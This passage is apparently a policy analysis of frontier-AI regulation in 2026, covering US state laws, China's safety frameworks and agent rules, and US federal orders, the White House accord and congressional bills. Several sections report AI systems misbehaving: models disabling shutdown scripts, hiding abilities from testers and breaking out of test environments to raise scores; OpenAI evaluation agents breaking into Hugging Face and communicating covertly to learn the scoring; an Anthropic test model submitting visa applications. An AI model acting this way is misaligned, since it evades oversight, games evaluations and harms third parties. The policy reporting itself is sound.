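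In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that the Illinois audits will deteriorate because developers choose and pay their auditors, who will compete to cause them the least trouble. He thinks Illinois lacks the expertise to run a technical audit programme for companies in other states, and that the act gives its agency no express power to write detailed rules. He does not blame the drafting.

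California and Illinois protect employees who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Bullock considers this essential because legal work on frontier models could still threaten the public. If a Californian employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous complaint channel and give complainants monthly updates.

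The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which may cover only reports of lawbreaking. New York's act has no such section. The legislature dropped whistleblower protection and audits before passing the original bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

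### The record so far

Of the three state laws, only California's has been in force for long, and the state keeps most of the evidence about it confidential by exempting incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. California's first anonymised report on incidents is not due until January 2027, and those from New York and Illinois are due in 2028 and 2029. Until then, outsiders can judge the laws mainly by the documents that companies publish.

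Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published a safety framework by 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, so the existence of a framework is little evidence of the law's effect. It would be fairer to judge the law by whether the frameworks have become more detailed and whether companies have followed them more closely, but there is little public evidence on either.

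Bullock gives xAI as a discouraging example. Although Musk often warns that superintelligence could threaten human existence, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones framework", which describes its precautions in "cursory and general terms". Bullock sees no realistic way to use the law to make xAI match its competitors. This is one researcher's reading, and California's Attorney General could still argue that a document can be too empty to "describe" anything, though the law's word "approaches" gives that argument little support.

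xAI has accepted more demanding terms in Europe. It signed the safety chapter of the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice but refused the rest, complaining that other parts of the AI Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the whole code. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta declined to sign, so it must demonstrate its compliance with the Act in some other way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

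### What a light law buys

Bullock thinks California was right to impose so little, even though he complains about xAI. A light law puts little burden on companies that already write frameworks, and SB 53 lets them put the required information in the technical document they would publish with a new model anyway. Legislators also don't have to write into law tests that may be obsolete a year later. The state loses very little if the developers' forecasts are wrong, and if they are right, officials will already have a channel for receiving incident reports and a habit of reading them, which are hard to create in an emergency.

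Newsom said information was missing when he vetoed SB 1047, and a governor who wants proof before accepting stricter rules should want a law that produces some. But SB 53 lets companies decide how much proof to produce. The Attorney General can enforce many promises against a developer that sets precise limits and describes its tests in full, but almost none against one that says it will "consider appropriate safeguards". The law could therefore encourage careful companies to write plans as vague as those of the least careful company.

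New York may have a partial remedy. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls its frameworks identical to California's, but the text differs in one respect, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. A cursory document that satisfies California's law might therefore not satisfy New York's. The state's Department of Financial Services can also consider additional reporting requirements and write rules, which could specify what "in detail" means. Bullock doubts that a New York financial regulator has the practical means, or the constitutional freedom, to supervise Californian software companies closely, and would rather the federal government did it. A federal bill that copies much of SB 53 would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks.

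## 2024 to 2026: China's guidance on loss of control and its rules for AI agents

The committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards has warned since 2024 that AI might one day compete with humans for control, but only in voluntary guidance. The binding rules of the same period deal mostly with problems officials can already see, such as fake videos and companion chatbots. In 2026 Chinese authorities published guidelines on AI agents and a court opinion on who pays when AI causes harm. Both set higher expectations for developers as AI becomes more autonomous, but neither requires them to get permission before building a powerful model.

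### Three editions of a safety framework

The committee, TC260, wrote its AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) dates the first edition to 9 September 2024. In it, TC260 would not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

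A year later the committee added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come first. It also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In a commentary on the CAC's website, quoted by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap" in the thinking behind the framework and said its aims included humanity's long-term survival.

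TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) comes close to the developers' own forecasts. According to its preface, AI is already showing a self-accelerating trend, with models that learn and improve themselves recursively, and people should watch whether they will lose the ability to predict and control its speed and direction. A box describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to raise their scores. The last case resembles a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

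Yet TC260 also makes AI innovation the "first priority". One sentence describes AI as the latest product of information technology, a tool for raising productivity and something that might escape human control. The committee promises to study guidelines for catastrophic risks, but an earlier edition already contained a call for such guidelines, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang et al., 2025).

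Guidance can still matter in China. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that regulators can measure companies against the framework, according to Hangzhou Net's *News 1+1: AI Safety Governance Upgraded Again* (2026). Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought the second edition might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

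TC260 issued a more practical guide to AI emergencies in the same month as the second edition, but the guide does not mention loss of control, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The guide sorts incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and grades them on four levels. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the most serious level. Concordia AI thought the guide's reporting channels could later be used for more extreme risks.

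### What companies must do

| Text | Legal force | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | Guidance | None | Recommendations for developers, service providers and users |
| Content labelling measures (in force from September 2025) | Binding | Offering the public an online service that makes or spreads AI-generated content | Label the content visibly and in the file's hidden data |
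| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (added October 2025) | Statute, but the article instructs the state | None for companies | The state supports AI research and improves ethics rules and risk monitoring |
| Opinions on AI agents (May 2026) | Joint guidelines from the CAC and other agencies | Developing or using an AI agent | Developers improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour; users keep the final decision |
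| Supreme People's Court opinion (September 2026) | Guidance to judges on existing law | A lawsuit involving AI | Providers of generative AI are liable if they were at fault; robots face a harsher standard |

The labelling measures are the most conventional of these texts, and officials enforce them. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the CAC sanctioned apps that year for breaking labelling rules, including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI. The measures apply to services already covered by earlier regulations on algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots, so they do not cover unreleased models. Another binding regulation, on AI companions, bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

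The amended Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank but requires the least of developers. Article 20 is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and Concordia AI concludes that the article creates no new obligations for developers.

The CAC's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect improper behaviour by an agent, intervene, block it and recover, and users should keep the final say over the agent's autonomous decisions. The document's title, *Implementation Opinions*, normally denotes a policy instruction, though Forkast calls it a regulation that "mandates" these measures. Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026) summarises a study of thirteen texts on agents, which names the EU's and Japan's AI acts as the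 binding legislation among them.

"Loss of control" also means something more modest here than in the framework. In a question-and-answer document that Forkast quotes, the CAC lists "loss of behavioral control" next to privacy leaks and unauthorised operations. An agent that spends a customer's money without asking would count. Giving the user the final say sensibly protects that customer, but it adds little protection when a developer sets thousands of agents to work on its own research, because the developer is then the user.

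**Liability.** The Supreme People's Court published its 24-article opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. China has no dedicated AI law, so the court drew on existing statutes such as the Civil Code, as it explains in *Supreme People's Court Issues Opinion on AI Disputes* (2026). A provider of generative software is liable for harm only if the court also finds the provider at fault. Yablonskaya (2026), citing the official commentary, reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that developers and providers bear a higher duty of care relative to users when the AI is more autonomous. The standard is stricter for AI with a physical body, such as a robot. The opinion also divides fault for self-driving accidents between drivers, carmakers and AI providers, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026).

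If a company's AI agent moves from drafting emails to sending them and signing contracts, the company must take more care, even though the law hasn't changed. Because the duty grows with the agent's autonomy, courts don't have to forecast what AI will do. But courts enforce the duty through lawsuits after someone has been harmed, and they can't make a company pay more than it owns, even if a catastrophe costs more.

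Treating robots more harshly than software follows the usual reasoning in product safety, that machines are more likely than programs to injure people. But a week after the court published its opinion, Wen said on state television that what agents do online now affects the physical world.

The court left some questions open, such as whether AI-generated content can be copyrighted. One reason was that AI was still in an early stage of development, according to *Technology Is Not an “Exemption Card”* (2026), an account of the drafting on the court's website. Newsom said much the same when he vetoed SB 1047, but the Chinese judges postponed only some questions and decided others.

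### How officials describe AI

Chinese policymakers "largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The best evidence that this view affects priorities comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank under the industry ministry. In November 2025 it proposed ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over AGI as very severe but unlikely in the near term, and so gave it "medium-low priority", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries ranked higher. The forecast plainly lowered the priority of loss of control, although the academy also wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

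President Xi Jinping gave the subject more prominence at the World AI Conference in July 2026. He said that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations compiled by an American institute that campaigns against superintelligence. Xi also said AI should "always remain under human control". Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, knew of no earlier occasion when Xi had used the phrase "loss of control" specifically about AI. But Arcesati found it unclear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about models with the wrong goals.

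In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributed the change to the progress of Chinese models. While those models lagged behind, officials treated the safety of the models themselves as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. As the models approached the frontier, officials became more forward-looking. If Lu is right, progress in China's own industry influenced officials' beliefs more than American developers' warnings did.

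"Control" can also mean the Communist Party's control. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six categories of AI risk in a September 2026 essay, starting with political security. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), Chen warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest, and he recommended stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and more domestic technology. Chen also worried about frontier models, but those he named, including Anthropic's Mythos, were American, and the danger was to Chinese infrastructure.

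China's planners expect AI to spread quickly under the state's direction, rather than over decades as the ordinary-technology view holds. Lee notes that the government's "AI+" programme aims for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development as "fearmongering".

Officials' language grew stronger again in November. The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considered this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the warning as its own view rather than policy. CNA's phrase fits China's binding requirements better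 than its leaders' current statements.

### Can fast rules replace foresight?

Wen described issuing three frameworks in three years as taking small steps quickly. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped write the latest edition, said in China National Radio's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026) that governance should develop alongside the technology. The advantage is that a Chinese agency has to predict only what will matter until its next document. In 2021 the European Commission had to guess what would matter when its law took effect years later, and it missed general-purpose models. Wen says the shift from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks came in late 2025, and the CAC had guidelines for agents by the following May.

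So far, however, China has used this speed mainly for guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that after issuing its generative AI rules, the CAC did not rush to add new binding rules and kept its influence through the yearly framework. An agency that can act quickly can also put off acting, because it can assume there will be time later.

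Yearly updates might not be frequent enough. They would come too late if AI made the sudden leap in intelligence that the second edition describes. Even without a leap, the length of task that AI can handle would grow eightfold between editions at the four-month doubling rate that Anthropic reports.

A regulator also has to notice the change before it can revise its rules. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media that China still lacked regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails. Revising rules quickly is a good substitute for predicting harm when the harm starts small and in public, as it did with face-swapping apps. When a danger develops inside a company, someone has to decide in advance what the company must report, which takes foresight no matter how quickly the agency can revise its rules.

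Some powers may also need a statute. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have explicit authority, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human existence. He admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law, according to Concordia AI's summary of his essay. The national legislature included AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

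### Private models and published weights

China's binding controls are strongest when a company offers a service to the public, because the 2023 rules can then require a security assessment and a filing. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China is therefore better prepared than it looks. A check at release gives officials a chance to hold back a dangerous chatbot, but it doesn't show them models that developers keep for research.

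The omission matters more as Chinese companies pursue automated AI research. Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports. If such a model broke into another firm's servers before its release, the victim could presumably sue, and the court's opinion would help a judge decide who was at fault. But the 2023 rules would not have required Zhipu to tell officials about the model beforehand.

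Open-weight models create a different problem because anyone can download their parameters and run them privately. A company that runs a downloaded model as a public chatbot in China has to follow the service rules, but a criminal who runs it privately will not file anything with regulators. An article in *Science*, whose co-authors include Zhou and a DeepSeek employee, describes Chinese regulation as exempting scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. It recommends "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, according to Concordia AI. TC260 acknowledges in its third edition that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that no developer can repair every copy.

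In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) ranked close to American models at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company conceded that it could not control how people modified the model once its weights were public. Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to investigate the July break-in after American models refused to help.

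In July, Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China nevertheless expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Chinese agencies could write such limits in weeks, but the limits would not apply to models that people had already downloaded.

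## April to December 2026: The US government turns to controls on frontier models

Until April 2026 the Trump administration dealt with the dangers of frontier AI mainly by trying to stop states from regulating it. By December it had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, persuaded six companies to promise outside audits and set up a task force with "superintelligence" in its name. Members of Congress were drafting bills that would let officials block a model before its release or limit how fast a company's models improve. The forced withdrawal was the only step by the administration that legally bound a company, and it relied on a law written for exports.

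| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview | The company's own decision | No government rule involved |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 sets up testing before release | The president's authority over federal agencies | No; it instructs agencies and invites companies to take part |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 | Export control powers | Yes, it bound Anthropic |
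| September | Trump and six companies agree an accord on superintelligence | None beyond the companies' own pledge | No, though Trump calls it "morally binding" |
| 15 October | The Super Intelligence Force adopts its charter | The president's authority over federal officials | No |
| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for audits and other controls | The September accord | No |

### Mythos and a voluntary test

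Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but kept it off general sale because of a leap in its hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

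The announcement was enough to change how officials in Washington talked about AI. Bullock recounts that after months of dismissing concerns about AI and national security, the administration began to talk about balancing innovation with safety. Officials even considered requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a frontier model, similar to the approval required for medicines.

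On 2 June, Trump signed a milder order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described it as a scaled-back order that retreated from stricter oversight. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. The developer may also give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may help choose those partners.

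This trigger depends on what a model can do, whereas California and the EU use training compute as a proxy for capability. Good tests will catch a model that hacks well even if it was trained with little compute. But the tests are secret, so a developer can't tell whether its model is covered, and they cover only one kind of danger. A model that could design a pathogen or do most of a company's AI research would not qualify if it were mediocre at hacking. The 30 days also come just before outsiders get the model, so the developer can first use it internally for as long as it likes.

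Biden had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers. Trump claimed no such power in the June order and specified that it should not be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, if the NSA defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relied on existing budgets, which left it unclear how agencies would pay for the new work.

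Three days later Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry so that their staff could use the most advanced models. The government was therefore asking to inspect models that it was also keen to buy.

### An export control on a chatbot

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred the company from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5. A public service cannot easily check every customer's nationality, and Bullock explains that the decision in practice required Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

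Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and know-how out of foreign hands. American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so there is some basis for applying it to users of a chatbot. But nobody designed these powers for frontier AI. Bullock considers their use here potentially open to legal challenge and objects that Anthropic had no due process. He does not say the decision was wrong, because people disagreed about how serious the vulnerability behind it was. He criticizes the government for apparently being taken by surprise and having to improvise.

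Ten days after Trump disclaimed mandatory approval, his administration had imposed something close to it on one model. The June order did not prevent this, because its licensing clause provides only that nothing in *that section* authorises a licence. The clause does not affect any other law.

The control did not become a lasting ban on models of this class. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use on 9 November, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2.

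Even so, developers had learned that the government could remove a model from the market within days of its launch. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. A company that fears another order has good reason to consult officials first, even though the June text makes this voluntary. But it has no published standard to build to, and no hearing if officials object.

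### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that supposedly isolated agents were communicating with one another. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. No criminal had misused a model and no customer was involved. A review before release would not have prevented the break-in, which happened during the kind of testing that such a review relies on.

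Members of Congress responded within days. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported on a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous. The companies would have to report incidents and build the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. California's legislature passed a similar shutdown requirement in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it.

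Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the bill responds to a July statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. The bill would help officials monitor the trend that worried these employees, but officials would need other powers to slow it.

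### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But he no longer treated the technology as modest. He said he would call it superintelligence, because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he believes this, he has a reason to want the technology secure and an equally strong reason not to slow it down.

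Later that month the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, joined Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to stronger internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. The accord also encourages the companies to meet regularly and agree on safety standards, as Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). Shortly before the accord, Trump had suggested that the Justice Department would watch the industry closely.

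Nguyen expects the companies to form a self-regulatory organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. He thinks this can work, but not if six companies decide what safety means, how to measure it and who judges the results. FINRA has thousands of members and an independent board, and it answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gets its powers from Congress. The accord has no such regulator, although Nguyen expects the task force to consider whether it needs one.

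Trump announced that task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

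The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice-chairs, is to build a system for companies to alert the government early to breaches and hacks. Federal officials thus began work on incident reporting about nine months after California's law made it compulsory, and so far they have only a warning to enforce it with.

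The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. By 31 December 2026 each of the six companies is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timetable for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

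Illinois will be the first state to require audits, starting in January 2028, and the White House is asking companies to have an auditor a year before that. But the Illinois law also sets rules on auditors' access and independence. A company could meet the White House deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, even on December 31.

### Five bills and where they stand

Congress had passed none of the main bills by early December. They will lapse when its term ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. The table gives the main differences.

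| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks models | Power to stop a model | Limit on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of 4 June; its sponsors introduced the frontier provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent auditors, every six months | Fines, but no clear power to block a model | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Original introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925; Democrat Lori Trahan has since revised it | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model | No direct limit |
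| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | No direct limit |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 December; not yet introduced | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders | CAISI can make companies set bounds and keep to them |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Unveiled on 23 September | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Ban on superintelligence; approval before public deployment | Pause until the department has written its rules |

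The first of these, the draft Great American AI Act, began as a bargain between Jay Obernolte and Trahan. Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support federal preemption. Trahan agreed and, Bullock says, gave Mythos as her reason. The draft runs to 269 pages and covers everything from frontier models to the workforce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release and later said, in Bullock's account, that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

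Seven weeks later Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* expresses surprise at the speed. The bill appeared on the same day as Lieu and Moran's, but its main provisions dated from June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, though Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan is still talking to him. Of the three newest bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its text was announced on 2 December, and Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to releases carried by Targeted News Service.

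### Which companies and models the bills cover

The Great American AI Act used the same revenue threshold as the state laws, $500 million a year, so it too would not have covered a well-funded start-up with few sales.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with that case better. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later substantial modification. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it has "initiated training" of such a model. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill tied coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development. Research spending is a better guide than sales if the concern is what a company does in its own laboratory.

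Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban based on what an AI can do. It would cover any AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. According to Roll Call, it would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

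Under such a rule, drafters do not have to guess how much compute makes a model dangerous. But a test based on capacity is easy to meet, because present-day models can already deceive people, and a coding agent can edit the software that runs it. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors evidently do not intend a literal reading. A court would need a way to distinguish a forbidden precursor from an ordinary chatbot capable of deception.

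### Who tests, and when

The Great American AI Act would have required large developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months. Unlike auditors in Illinois, this auditor would have to judge whether the company's precautions were adequate. The auditor would have full access to records, staff and systems. CAISI would license the auditors, write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licences. This partly answers Bullock's objection that auditors under the Illinois scheme compete to please the companies that pay them.

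Under the draft, a company that failed to hire an auditor or open its records could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month's delay might cost $30 million. The draft was weaker on enforcing the safeguards themselves, because it was unclear whether CAISI could do anything if the auditor found them inadequate. Bullock thinks the agency might have tried to use its rulemaking power to create a remedy, but that courts have grown sceptical of agencies doing this.

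The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet government standards, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Government testers do not depend on a developer for their next contract, and they can see classified information about threats. But the government has to hire them, at public salaries, from the small group of people whom frontier developers want to employ. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), though his MONITOR Act relies on independent verification organisations for testing.

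The bills differ just as much on internal deployment. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it for research until June and then wants to sell it. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would need approval for the sale in June. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test the model in January, before the company's own staff could use it. Sanders and Casar would have required the company to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before the public could use the model. Approval in June comes at the right time if most of the risk comes from customers, but five months late if it comes from a model that helps to build its successor.

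### Stopping a model

All three of the newest bills include a federal power to block a release, which would give the government openly what it obtained in June through export law. The SAFE AI Act would give this power to the Commerce Secretary, who could refuse a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous and could also issue emergency orders. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes the emergency power as a targeted one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The outline also promises due process, which Anthropic did not get in June.

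The use of the new powers depends heavily on who is Commerce Secretary. Howard Lutnick, who holds the office, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns and had not publicly changed his mind by the time Bullock wrote. He could legally leave the powers unused. Writing about the Great American AI Act, Bullock argued that it is still worth having the legal framework in place for a later government that wants to use it.

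Anthropic has also been circulating a draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the leaked text is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thinks the company put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Amodei had called for developers to slow down a month earlier.

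### Limiting how fast models improve

The most unusual clause in any of these bills would let CAISI require a company to set and keep to bounds on how quickly its models' capabilities grow. The SAFE AI Act alternatively allows bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development.

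Limits on inputs are easier to check than limits on capabilities. A company might agree to cap the computing power it uses for a training run, and an inspector could compare that cap with the company's hardware records. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so models could keep improving rapidly within the limit. A limit on capabilities targets what matters, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it. The developer could break the rule by accident and then have to decide what to do with a model it was not supposed to have.

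Developers do not agree on the measure either. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies adopt evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The SAFE AI Act leaves this dispute to CAISI.

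The clause requiring "meaningful" human oversight has a similar difficulty. OpenAI plans for its automated researcher to work under human supervision, so it would presumably say it already meets the requirement. The rule's effect would depend on whether "meaningful" meant a person approving each experiment or reading a weekly summary.

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to tackle the pace of development directly. Sanders and Casar arguably did so earlier, when they proposed in September to pause advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules. The SAFE AI Act would instead let development continue at a speed that officials could adjust. Limits on pace entered these bills only after April 2026.

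Much else in these measures predates 2026. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the department would have had to report on "scheming behaviors", self-replication and "automated AI development capabilities", and recommend licensing requirements. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* adds that the department would have had to consider whether AI could reach superintelligence, with nationalisation among the possible responses, and send Congress a detailed plan within 360 days.

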